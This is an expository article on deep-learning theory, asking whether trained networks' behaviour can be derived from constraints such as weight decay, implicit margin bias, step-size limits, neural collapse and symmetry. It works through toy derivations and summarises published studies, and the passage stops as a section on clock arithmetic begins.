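# Does the behaviour of neural networks follow from mathematical constraints?

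## What does it mean to say that a network's behaviour follows from constraints?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training program then changes the settings in small steps until the function does well on a set of examples. Image classifiers, chatbots and game-playing programs are all made this way. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, so researchers trying to understand it have mostly studied it as biologists study an organism, by measuring its parts and interfering with them.

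Some researchers think that part of what a network does, perhaps a great deal, follows from constraints. A constraint is anything that limits the learned solution from outside or before training starts: the objective, the architecture, the learning rule, regularities in the data, or a bound on information. Training is an optimisation, and mathematicians can often calculate the outcome of an optimisation from its conditions, as they can calculate the shape of a soap film from the wire frame that holds it.

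### How a network computes and learns

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the simplest kind of network, in which information passes through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input. The architecture specifies the number of neurons, their connections and their nonlinear function, and so defines a family of functions. A particular set of weights picks out one function from that family.

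Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it. At each step the program computes the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves each weight the opposite way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × that weight's entry in the gradient

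A random number called the seed determines the randomly drawn starting weights and the order of the training data. Many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It pulls each weight towards zero unless shrinking it would make the errors worse. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) lists GPT-3, LLaMA, Llama 2 and the image model ViT among the systems whose makers reported a decay strength of 0.1.

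Language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. For each query, it turns the scores into proportions, uses them to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the residual stream. In most language models, a mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

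Activations often have thousands of dimensions, so researchers commonly view them using principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most, in decreasing order of variation. The first two or three are enough for a plot, but the plot omits any variation in the remaining directions.

### Nothing secret, and still hard to understand

Anyone who trains a network knows the four ingredients that produce it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list these as the architecture, the data, the task (the objective that the loss expresses) and the learning rule, which includes the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. The equations that govern training are in the source code, whereas a physicist facing a new system has to infer its equations of motion from observation. An experimenter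 can also record every weight, activation and gradient during training. Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a physics-like theory of training, and they say that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

In one sense, the behaviour of every network follows trivially from the four ingredients, because running the training program with a fixed seed produces the network. The claim worth debating is that we can use a shorter calculation to find some property of the trained network without running the training or looking at the weights.

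Knowing a rule exactly does not guarantee a quicker way to find its result than applying it step by step. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with the logistic map, which takes a number x to 4x(1 − x). Starting at 0.51, ten applications give about 0.530; starting at 0.52, they give about 0.996. They argue that training behaves somewhat similarly. It is sensitive to how the program draws the starting weights. In experiments they cite, a network converged when its starting weights came from one random distribution and failed to converge when they came from another that differed in a single parameter. Training also involves feedback, because the update to each weight depends on a gradient that depends on all the weights, and every update changes the next gradient. The course of training also varies with the data. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the difficulty may be irreducible, because removing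 these properties would change how networks learn.

A network's behaviour also depends on its training data, which may have no short description. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet the trained network has millions of weights. They note that three rules make a tic-tac-toe player unbeatable, even though 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody had found a similarly compact set of rules for Go. They argue that most of what a capable network learns comes from particular facts about the world, such as what balloons are made of and who tends to hold them, which no formula can shorten. They recommend studying objectives, architectures and learning rules, which are short enough to understand.

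These arguments apply most strongly to details and may not apply to a theory of averages. Stein and Raidl acknowledge in a footnote that researchers can use the standard predator-prey model to describe how the two populations change even where they cannot usefully solve for individual animals. Simon and colleagues place their hopes in coarse statistics of this kind. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the analogy with gases behind this approach, at least for brains. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the memory of a lifetime. Whether a trained network is more like a gas or a brain probably depends on which of its properties one is studying.

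### Three strengths of the claim

"Behaviour follows from constraints" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The weakest version of this claim is that constraints rule out some behaviours. In a language model that masks later tokens, the tenth word of a sentence cannot affect the prediction of the fifth, whatever the weights are. We can be certain of results like this without a theory of training, but they usually leave an enormous range of behaviour possible.

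A stronger claim is that constraints let us predict a particular structure in the trained network, or the average value of some quantity such as its error rate on new examples. A well-studied candidate for such a structure is neural collapse, in which a classifier's last-layer activations settle into a symmetrical arrangement late in training. Simon and colleagues ask only for predictions of this kind, not a theory that describes everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world.

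The sufficiency claim is that constraints alone determine a network's behaviour. If so, someone who knew the four ingredients could work out how the network would respond to a new input, and would learn nothing more by inspecting its internals.

Sufficiency depends on how similar the good solutions to a task are. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, picture all the possible settings of a system as a landscape whose height is performance on a task. If there is a single peak and every good solution lies close to it, any system that does the task had to turn out roughly as it did. If there are many peaks far apart, the system is mostly an accident of history, and we can infer from the task only that the system's features were enough to do it.

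Cao and Yamins think that vision lies nearer the single-peak end. Their evidence comes from convolutional networks, an architecture for images, which researchers trained to recognise objects without using any brain recordings. The networks' hidden layers predicted the responses of neurons along the primate visual pathway as well as, or better than, models fitted directly to the neural data. This strongly supports a prediction claim but gives much less support to sufficiency, because two systems can have the same typical response patterns and still respond differently to an unusual picture. A more recent article, *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), similarly argues that once we grant the brain is a neural network, relatively few further biological details constrain the best algorithm. The details that still matter include those that break the symmetry between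 otherwise interchangeable neurons.

### Deriving and interpreting

Deriving a property of a trained network means calculating it from the architecture, data, objective and learning rule, without looking inside the network. Interpreting a network means inspecting it to form a hypothesis about what it computes, then testing that hypothesis by measurement or intervention. The field of mechanistic interpretability takes this second approach to reverse-engineer the internal mechanisms of trained networks.

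Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field a strange science. Its objects are mathematical functions with exact weights, and every experiment repeats perfectly, yet researchers still have to work as naturalists do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation should reproduce the network's outputs and that its intermediate steps should also match the activations at each layer, so that the explanation reaches the answer in the same way as the network.

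That standard is difficult to meet. A probe, a small model that reads some quantity off the activations, may succeed even though the network never uses that information. An intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes earlier researchers as too quick to infer use from a successful probe, or a component's computation from an intervention, and proposes principles for getting from one class of evidence to the next.

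Derivations can also go wrong because the mathematics usually describes an ideal case, such as the best possible solution, infinitely small training steps or infinitely wide layers, which a real network may never come close to. Derivations have difficulty with questions of meaning, too. Simon and colleagues concede that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer these on its own, and they challenge anyone who doubts this to write down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values. They expect learning mechanics to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology.

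Both methods end in measurement, since someone has to look inside the network to check whether a derived structure is there. They differ in where the hypothesis comes from, which affects what the measurement can prove. A case with only two weights is small enough to show this completely.

### Two weights whose product is 6

A network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b outputs ab times the input. If every output in the training data is six times its input, the network fits the data perfectly whenever ab = 6. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, including 2 and 3, 1 and 6, and −½ and −12, so the data do not determine the weights.

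Weight decay can. Suppose that training finds, among all the pairs that fit, the one with the smallest sum of squares:

minimise a² + b² subject to ab = 6

The square of any number is at least zero, so (a − b)² ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab = 12, with equality only when a = b. The answer is therefore a = b = √6, about 2.449, at a cost of 12. The pair 2 and 3 costs 13, and 1 and 6 costs 37. (The pair −√6 and −√6 also costs 12. Nothing in the problem prefers one sign to the other, so the starting weights decide.)

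An interpreter would train the network, read off 2.449 twice and conjecture that the two weights are always equal. The derivation shows that they are equal, and why, without any training. The penalty makes the two weights equal in size, and would do so even if every output were ten times its input, but the value 6 comes from the data. Someone who knew the architecture and the penalty but had seen no examples could correctly describe this network's internal structure and still be unable to predict its output for an input of 1.

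Real training imposes no hard condition that ab = 6. It adds the penalty to the error and minimises the total, which in this case is ½(6 − ab)² + ½λ(a² + b²), where λ is the strength of the decay. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which gives two equations:

(6 − ab)b = λa and (6 − ab)a = λb

Multiplying the left-hand equation by a and the right-hand one by b, then subtracting, gives a² = b². Substituting this back gives ab = 6 − λ. With λ = 0.1 the product is 5.9, slightly below the value in the data, and once λ reaches 6 both weights are zero. Kobayashi and colleagues derive the same formula for networks with many weights, where λ is subtracted from each singular value of a product of two matrices. The singular values measure how strongly the product acts in different directions.

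Without any penalty, a² and b² need not end up equal. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes, which is a special case of a conservation law that Simon and colleagues describe for networks without nonlinear functions. If a starts at 3 and b at 0, the difference stays at 9, and training ends at a² = 12 and b² = 3, so a is about 3.46 and b about 1.73. Their product is 6, as needed to fit the data, and a² + b² is 15. With the penalty, a² − b² shrinks exponentially, faster for larger λ, so the effect of the unequal start fades.

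The toy result generalises. Kobayashi and colleagues show that if a network uses a product ABᵀ of two weight matrices, as attention layers do, and training penalises the squared entries of both, then AᵀA = BᵀB wherever the gradient is zero, for any differentiable loss. For single numbers, this reduces to a² = b². The "Neural Balance Theorem" in *PathProx* (2022) states that at a minimum of the penalised loss, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length, provided that scaling up the neuron's input scales its output by the same factor.

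### Five tests for a derivation

The algebra above is beyond dispute, but a theorem about an idealised network may still say nothing true about a real one. Each derivation in the sections that follow faces the same five tests:

1. The prediction came before the measurement.
2. The theorist fitted few quantities to the results.
3. The prediction excludes what a rival account predicts.
4. Changing the constraint changes the result as predicted.
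5. The result holds in models that nobody built to suit the theory.

Predicting a result in advance matters because a theorist who already knows the result can adjust the assumptions, perhaps without noticing, until the derivation arrives at it, and the theory of neural networks has many idealisations to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how philosophers have disagreed about the value of prediction since the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. Mill and Keynes have a point, since a fact does not become better evidence because of its date. A derivation of an effect that experimenters found first fails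 the test as stated, but it may still deserve some credit. The philosopher John Worrall's condition is that the theorist did not need the effect to construct the theory.

For a related reason, a theory gets less support from data used to fit its free numbers. Worrall's example is the wave theory of light, which does not by itself fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can compute the wavelength from the bright and dark fringes of a two-slit experiment, but those fringes then lend little support to the wave theory, because they were used to set its free number. If the same wavelength correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result does support the theory. A theory with many free numbers can also fit the noise in the data. The balance result avoids both problems because it predicts a² = b² with no adjustable numbers.

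If every account makes the same prediction, testing it cannot decide between them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks for severe tests, meaning tests that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. Checking that weight decay makes the product smaller is not a severe test. Suppose a rival theorist treats the product of the two weights as a single weight under the same penalty. The best value is then 6/(1 + λ), while the derivation for two weights gives 6 − λ. At λ = 1 these formulas give 3 and 5, and at λ = 6 they give about 0.86 and exactly zero. Measuring the product at either setting would tell the two accounts apart.

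Changing a constraint helps test whether it causes a structure, because a structure that appears in a network trained with weight decay may have another cause. Kobayashi and colleagues trained two five-by-five matrices so that their product would match a target with strengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and repeated the run with different amounts of decay. As the decay λ increased, each strength fell linearly to zero, the weakest first. The two matrices became balanced exponentially fast in every run except the one without decay, as the theory predicts.

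That experiment used a network as simple as the one in the theory. Theorists often leave out nonlinear functions, assume convenient input data or choose the starting weights carefully, and a result may depend on those choices, so it matters that the effect also appears in other networks. In attention layers, the theory predicts that decay will lower the rank of the matrix products, that is, the number of independent directions in which they act. Kobayashi and colleagues found a significant reduction in language and vision models that they trained with decay. In some cases the reduction hurt performance, so engineers are unlikely to have built it in on purpose. They also report signs of it in the published weights of Llama 2. This evidence is the closest to practice but the weakest evidence that decay causes the reduction, because showing that would require a second Llama 2 trained without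 decay.

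## Does training a network solve a constrained optimisation problem?

When engineers add weight decay, they write a constraint into the training objective. Even without it, gradient descent favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, a preference called the implicit bias of training. For several kinds of network, theorists have worked out which constrained problem gradient descent is in effect solving. But for deep networks, there is often no guarantee that training finds the best solution to that problem.

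### From a penalty to a limit

Suppose that training minimises the loss plus ½λ times the sum of the squared weights, and that it reaches the lowest possible total. Call the sum of the squared weights at that point S. Any other weights whose squares sum to S or less incur no more penalty, so if they had a lower loss they would have a lower total as well, which is impossible. The penalised solution therefore also solves a problem with a hard limit:

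minimise the loss subject to (sum of squared weights) ≤ S

In the network whose two weights should multiply to 6, a decay of 0.1 gave a product of 5.9. The squares of the weights then sum to 11.8, and no pair of weights within that limit has a product closer to 6. Stronger decay gives a lower limit. However, the engineer chooses the decay strength λ and learns the limit S only after training. Some limits may also correspond to no value of λ, because the loss of a neural network has many separate valleys.

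Mathematicians identify candidate solutions to constrained optimisation problems with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. These resemble four facts about a ball at rest on sloping ground inside a fenced field. The ball is inside the field. The fences can push it inwards but cannot pull it outwards. A fence that the ball is not touching exerts no force. The forces from the other fences exactly cancel the pull of the slope. For a neural network, the KKT conditions are the same four facts about its weights, with a number called a multiplier in place of the force from each fence.

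A set of weights that meets all four conditions is a KKT point. A KKT point need not be the best solution, just as a ball can come to rest in a hollow well above the lowest ground in a field. It is guaranteed to be the best only in favourable cases, such as when the function being minimised is shaped like a single bowl and the set of allowed weights has no inward bends.

### Training without a penalty

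Logistic regression is a one-layer network that answers yes or no. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. The loss on a training example is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the total, with its sign flipped if the right answer is no. When the network is right, m is positive, and the loss falls towards zero as m grows but never reaches it. If some choice of weights gets every training example right, gradient descent can always lower the loss by making the weights larger, so they grow forever. Doubling all the weights changes none of the answers, so the answers depend only on the direction in which the weights grow.

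Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction tends to the same limit from any starting weights, provided the step size is small enough. The limit is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary between yes and no that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. It solves the problem

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to m ≥ 1 for every training example

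where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. An example lies at a distance m/‖w‖ from the boundary, so holding the smallest m at 1 while shortening w widens the gap. No line of the training program mentions this gap.

Three training examples are enough to see how it happens. Suppose that (1, 0) and (3, 2) should get a yes and (0, −1) should get a no. The weights (1, 1) give outputs of 1, 5 and −1, which are all correct, and the two nearest examples lie about 0.71 from the boundary. The weights (1, ½) are also right on all three but leave one example only 0.45 away. For (1, 1), the balance-of-forces condition amounts to writing the weights as a sum of training examples, with the sign of the no example flipped and a non-negative multiplier on each:

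(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 0 × (3, 2)

The multiplier on (3, 2) is zero because that example is not on the margin. Gradient descent also comes to nearly ignore it, because an example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as e^−m. Once both weights have grown to about log t, where t is the training time, the pull is about 1/t for each of the two near examples and about 1/t⁵ for the far one. The far example therefore has almost no influence late in training, though it matters early on.

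The direction converges very slowly. The loss shrinks as 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and its limit typically shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving that distance means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to keep training long after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training data. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds that standard bounds on the error rate for new examples improve as the margin grows. The implicit bias therefore helps to explain why linear classifiers generalise.

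The constraint depends partly on the learning rule. Soudry and colleagues point out that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a margin that measures the length of w as the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias again.

### Deep networks reach KKT points

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and output zero otherwise, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms (constants that a neuron adds to its sum). The power is then the number of layers.

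Lyu and Li assume that the loss has an exponential tail, as the usual classification losses do, and that at some point training classifies every example correctly with a small enough loss. They prove that from then on, a smoothed version of the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, never decreases. They also prove that any direction the weights approach is a KKT point of the same margin problem, with the output of the deep network in place of the linear one. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small steps.

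Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, agree with the trend. The margin of a convolutional network kept increasing slowly after the network had fitted the data, even when the network had bias terms, which the theorem does not cover. After 10,000 passes through the data, the adjusted margin was about 0.00018 with a fixed step size and about 0.0012 with a schedule that enlarged the steps as the loss fell.

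Lyu and Li state that a KKT point may not have the largest possible margin. For example, suppose that a network's output on its only training example is ab + 2cd, where a, b, c and d are weights, and that this output must be at least 1. The smallest sum of squared weights that achieves this is 1, with a = b = 0 and c = d = 1/√2. Setting a = b = 1 and c = d = 0 gives a sum of 2, but it is also a KKT point, because while c and d are both zero, a tiny change to either has no effect on the output. Gradient descent that starts with c and d at zero never moves them. A ReLU network can get stuck in the same way from an ordinary random start, because a neuron that outputs zero on every training example has no gradient.

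Knowing the constrained problem therefore narrows down the solution but does not determine it. Training can approach different KKT points depending on the seed and the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that each method in a family of steepest-descent methods leads to KKT points of a margin problem with its own measure of length. Lyu and Li's result is the special case for ordinary length.

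### Recovering training images from weights

If the weights of a real network come close to a KKT point, they should carry a record of the training data, because the balance-of-forces condition has the training examples in it:

weights = sum over examples of (multiplier × label × gradient of the output at that example)

The label is +1 or −1, and the gradient here measures how the output changes with each weight. Someone who has the weights but not the data can treat the examples and multipliers as unknowns and try to solve for them.

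Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, reconstructed training images from small classifiers. One network learned to tell animals from vehicles using 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour images, and another learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 500 MNIST images. The photograph network has about four million weights, which give about four million equations for roughly 1.5 million unknown pixel values. The researchers started with 1,000 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels and multipliers to make the two sides of the equation match, penalising negative multipliers and pixel values outside the allowed range.

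Dozens of the noise images turned into slightly grainy copies of actual training images. This is a demanding test of the theorem, which Lyu and Li had published three years earlier, because a method built on a false equation would have been unlikely to reproduce them. Haim and colleagues found good copies only of images on the margin, which also fits the theory, since examples off the margin have a multiplier of zero and drop out of the equation. When they used a common earlier technique, searching for inputs that drive the output to extremes, they got blurry averages of each class.

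However, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that infinitely many datasets other than the true one can satisfy the equation. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient changes linearly with the input as long as the same neurons stay active. One training image x can then be replaced by two images, x + v and x − v, each with half the multiplier, without changing the sum. If the training images do not span the space of possible inputs, the substitutes can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. For example, 500 photographs cannot span a space of 3,072 dimensions. In the experiments by Refael and colleagues, the less the attacker knew about the range of the data, the further the reconstructions were from the real images. The reconstructions by Haim and colleagues therefore depended partly on the allowed pixel range they supplied.

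Haim and colleagues got better copies by training for longer, which seems to conflict with Refael and colleagues' finding that networks closer to a KKT point are harder to invert. Neither finding casts doubt on the equation. The larger worry is scale. Haim and colleagues chose conditions to suit the theorem, including a million passes through the data, tiny starting weights in the first layer and almost no bias terms, although they also recovered images from a network with bias terms throughout. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), attacks of this type have worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly for simple fully connected networks. They provide little evidence about whether a large model trained in the ordinary way ever gets close to a KKT point.

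### The limit set by the step size

The theorems about margins assume small steps, sometimes infinitely small ones. Real steps are larger, and their size imposes a constraint of its own. Consider a single weight x with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, a measure of how steeply the sides of the valley bend upwards. The gradient is hx, so a step of size η takes x to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

If ηh is between 0 and 2, the factor 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so x moves towards the bottom of the valley. If ηh exceeds 2, the factor is below −1, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other, landing further up each time. With η = 0.1, the limit on the curvature is 20. At a curvature of 19, fifty steps shrink x to about 0.5% of its starting value, and at 21 they multiply it by about 117. With many weights, the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, has to stay below 2/η.

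Training can work even when the sharpness does not stay under this limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, using full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the entire training set. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. On CIFAR-10, standard networks did this at every reasonable step size.

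This result does well on the tests for a derivation. The threshold comes from old mathematics, and no number in it was fitted to the networks. Cohen and colleagues also changed the constraint by training a network with a step size of 2/200 until its sharpness settled near 200, then cutting the step size to 2/300. The sharpness began climbing at once and stopped only when the network was back at the edge of stability. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, changes the theoretical limit, and the sharpness levelled off at the new limit. They describe gradient descent in this regime as acting like a constrained optimiser that lowers the loss while holding the sharpness at 2/η.

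Adding a second weight is enough to show why training does not diverge. Let the loss be ½sx², where the curvature s is now a weight as well. The gradient for s is ½x², so every step lowers s by ½ηx². When s is above 2/η, x swings more widely with each step, so s falls faster until it drops below 2/η and the swings shrink. In a real network the sharpness then starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

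*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) uses this mechanism to predict the whole path of training. Averaged over time, the oscillations act as a penalty on sharpness. Only one strength of penalty holds the sharpness at 2/η, so the prediction has no parameters to fit. The averaged path is ordinary gradient descent with infinitely small steps, minus the part of each step that would have raised the sharpness. For an image transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the predicted path stayed close to the real one through thousands of steps, while the path calculated without the limit on sharpness drifted steadily away. The calculation also gave the right size for the oscillations.

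The derivation is informal, and it assumes that the sharpness tends to keep rising, which no theory yet explains. In practice, engineers compute each step from a small random batch of examples. Cohen and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that the sharpness then does not level off at any fixed value, although the step size and batch size still influence it strongly. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) tries to explain the number 2/η itself, using a function of two successive points on the training path. Setting one of the function's derivatives to zero gives the gradient step, and comparing one step with the next gives the threshold.

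### Neural collapse

The margin and the step size constrain the weights as a whole. Neural collapse is a much more specific structure, and experimenters found it before theorists did. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers well past the point where they stopped making mistakes on the training images. They then examined the last-layer activations, the vectors from which a classifier computes its score for each class.

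Papyan and colleagues found that the activations of training images in each class had drawn together around the class mean. The class means, measured from their common average, had become equal in length, and the angles between them had become equal and as wide as possible. The weight vector that scores each class had come to point in the same direction as that class's mean. They list a fourth property, which follows from these, that the network assigns each image to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

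A short calculation gives the angle. Take K vectors of length 1 that add up to zero, with the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is K, from each vector with itself, plus K(K − 1)c, from the pairs. Since the sum is zero,

K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1)

No arrangement can have a lower average cosine, because the squared length of the vectors' sum is never negative. With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions. With three, they lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and with four they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand.

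The experiments covered seven image collections, from MNIST to ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), and three families of networks, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks with a range of learning rates, always using weight decay, and analysed the most accurate network for each combination of family and collection. During training, the lengths of the class means became more equal and the cosines approached −1/(K − 1).

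### Why collapse is the cheapest arrangement

Theorists explained collapse with a simplified model that ignores every layer except the last. The model treats the last-layer activations as free variables, as if the rest of the network could map each training image to any point. They then looked for the activations and final weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty on the size of both.

Most of the answer follows from simple arguments. For fixed final weights, the usual classification loss is convex in the activations, so the loss at an average is never more than the average of the losses. Moving every activation in a class to the class mean therefore cannot raise the loss, and it lowers the penalty unless the activations were already identical. The final weights line up with the class means for much the same reason that the two weights multiplying to 6 came out equal. If every class has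 the same number of examples, the class means are evenly spaced because bringing two closer together raises the loss by more than moving others apart can lower it.

A real network can't set its activations freely, however. It has to compute them from the images using weights that are also penalised, and moving some images' activations to the right place may add a lot to the penalty. Critics also pointed out that gradient descent on free activations follows a different course from gradient descent on a whole network. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, answered the first objection for networks with residual connections, in which each block adds to its input instead of replacing it.

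A single number illustrates the main idea. Suppose that a network must turn 1 into e, about 2.718, and that each block multiplies its input by 1 + x, where x is its weight and adds a penalty of x². One block needs x = 1.718, for a penalty of 2.95. Ten blocks need only x = 0.105 each, and the total penalty drops to 0.11. With a hundred blocks, it is 0.01. In a deep enough network, moving the activations anywhere adds almost no penalty, so the best arrangement is the one that is best for the last layer, which is collapse.

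The theorem covers every global optimum, meaning every set of weights with the lowest possible penalised loss. In a deep enough network all of these are close to collapse, and the distance shrinks as the depth grows. It assumes the following:

- Each class has the same number of examples.
- The weights carry a penalty, and layer normalisation rescales the activations between blocks.
- Identical inputs always have the same label.
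- The activation vectors of a transformer have at least 2V + 2 entries, where V is the number of different tokens. This is for convenience in the proof, and a looser bound would do.
- Each block has one layer of weights in its feedforward part. With two, as in most transformers, the penalty must weaken as the depth increases.

The last assumption is the most awkward. With two weights per block, each block multiplies its input by 1 + x², and the total penalty no longer falls as blocks are added. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset for which collapse then cannot be reached if the penalty's strength is held constant. It is an open question how close real networks of this type should come to collapse.

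They also tested the prediction about depth by training ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks on digits, photographs and film reviews, with five seeds per setting. Collapse became tighter with depth, even though gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find a global optimum. They left out some language runs that failed to converge.

### A cheaper arrangement that training often misses

Collapse was already known when theorists derived it, so derivations that predict something else are more telling evidence. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) extends the simplified model so that several layers follow the free activations. With more than two layers and more than two classes, collapse is no longer the best solution.

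The reason is a bias towards low rank, like the one that Kobayashi and colleagues found in attention layers. In a network of L linear layers, a signal of strength s along one direction needs a weight of s^(1/L) in each layer, so the total penalty is L × s^(2/L). For large L this is close to L whatever the value of s, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of directions in use. Collapse with ten classes uses nine directions, whereas ten points spaced around a circle use only two, and a linear layer can still separate them if they are far enough from the centre. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) proves a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use.

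In these models, collapse is not the best solution, but gradient descent often finds it, although Súkeník and colleagues also saw low-rank structure emerge in their 2024 experiments, including those on real data. Garrod and Keating argue that collapsed solutions are more common in the loss landscape than the alternatives, so training is more likely to end at one. If they are right, explaining collapse requires considering the path training takes as well as the optimum.

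The 2025 theorem relies instead on residual connections. A residual block with zero weights passes its input along unchanged and incurs no penalty, so extra layers no longer add a penalty for each direction in use, and collapse is optimal again. This argument applies to ResNets and transformers, but not to the VGG networks in which Papyan and colleagues saw collapse, because those have no residual connections. Explaining collapse in VGG networks still seems to require an argument about the path training takes.

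### Language models and new examples

Language models don't fit the original definition of collapse well. Their classes are the possible next tokens, and K equally spaced class means need at least K − 1 dimensions. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, but its activation vectors have at most 1,600 entries. Many different words can also follow the same text, and a network cannot send one context to several class means at once. Súkeník and colleagues agree that collapse shouldn't be expected when a model trains on ordinary text, but they say the reduction to free activations still holds. At its global optimum, a deep enough transformer that meets their conditions will approach whatever arrangement is best in the simplified model for a given kind of text. To find that arrangement for realistic text, theorists would have to solve the simplified model, which they have so far done only in special cases.

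Whether collapse helps a network generalise is also disputed. Papyan and colleagues saw accuracy on new images improve during collapse and presented better generalisation as one of its benefits. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet's activations collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images but not in the same way on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on new data or on a new task.

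Collapse is not necessary for good performance either. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, point to reversible networks, whose inputs can be recovered from their activations. These networks can barely squeeze a class into a point, yet they generalise as well as the best conventional networks. Adilova and colleagues call collapse sufficient for generalisation because it makes the classes easy to separate, but this can be true only if new examples also collapse onto the right points.

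The 2025 theorem gives a further reason for doubt because it requires identical inputs to share a label but does not require the labels to make sense. Randomly shuffling the labels of a balanced set of distinct photographs would still leave the global optimum of a deep enough network close to collapse. A network cannot learn to classify new photographs from shuffled labels, so collapse on the training set cannot be what makes a network generalise.

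## Can symmetry predict what a network learns?

The even spacing in neural collapse reflects a symmetry. If every class has the same number of examples, swapping two classes leaves the theorists' simplified problem unchanged. Other tasks have different symmetries. For example, adding five hours works the same way at any time of day. Mathematicians have classified the ways such symmetries can act on vectors, and theorists have used this classification to calculate what individual neurons learn to compute in small networks. Since 2026, theorists have applied similar mathematics to the arrangement of language models' representations of months, years, musical chords and stars.

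### Clock arithmetic and groups

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Arithmetic modulo 5 works the same way with the numbers 0 to 4. For example, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

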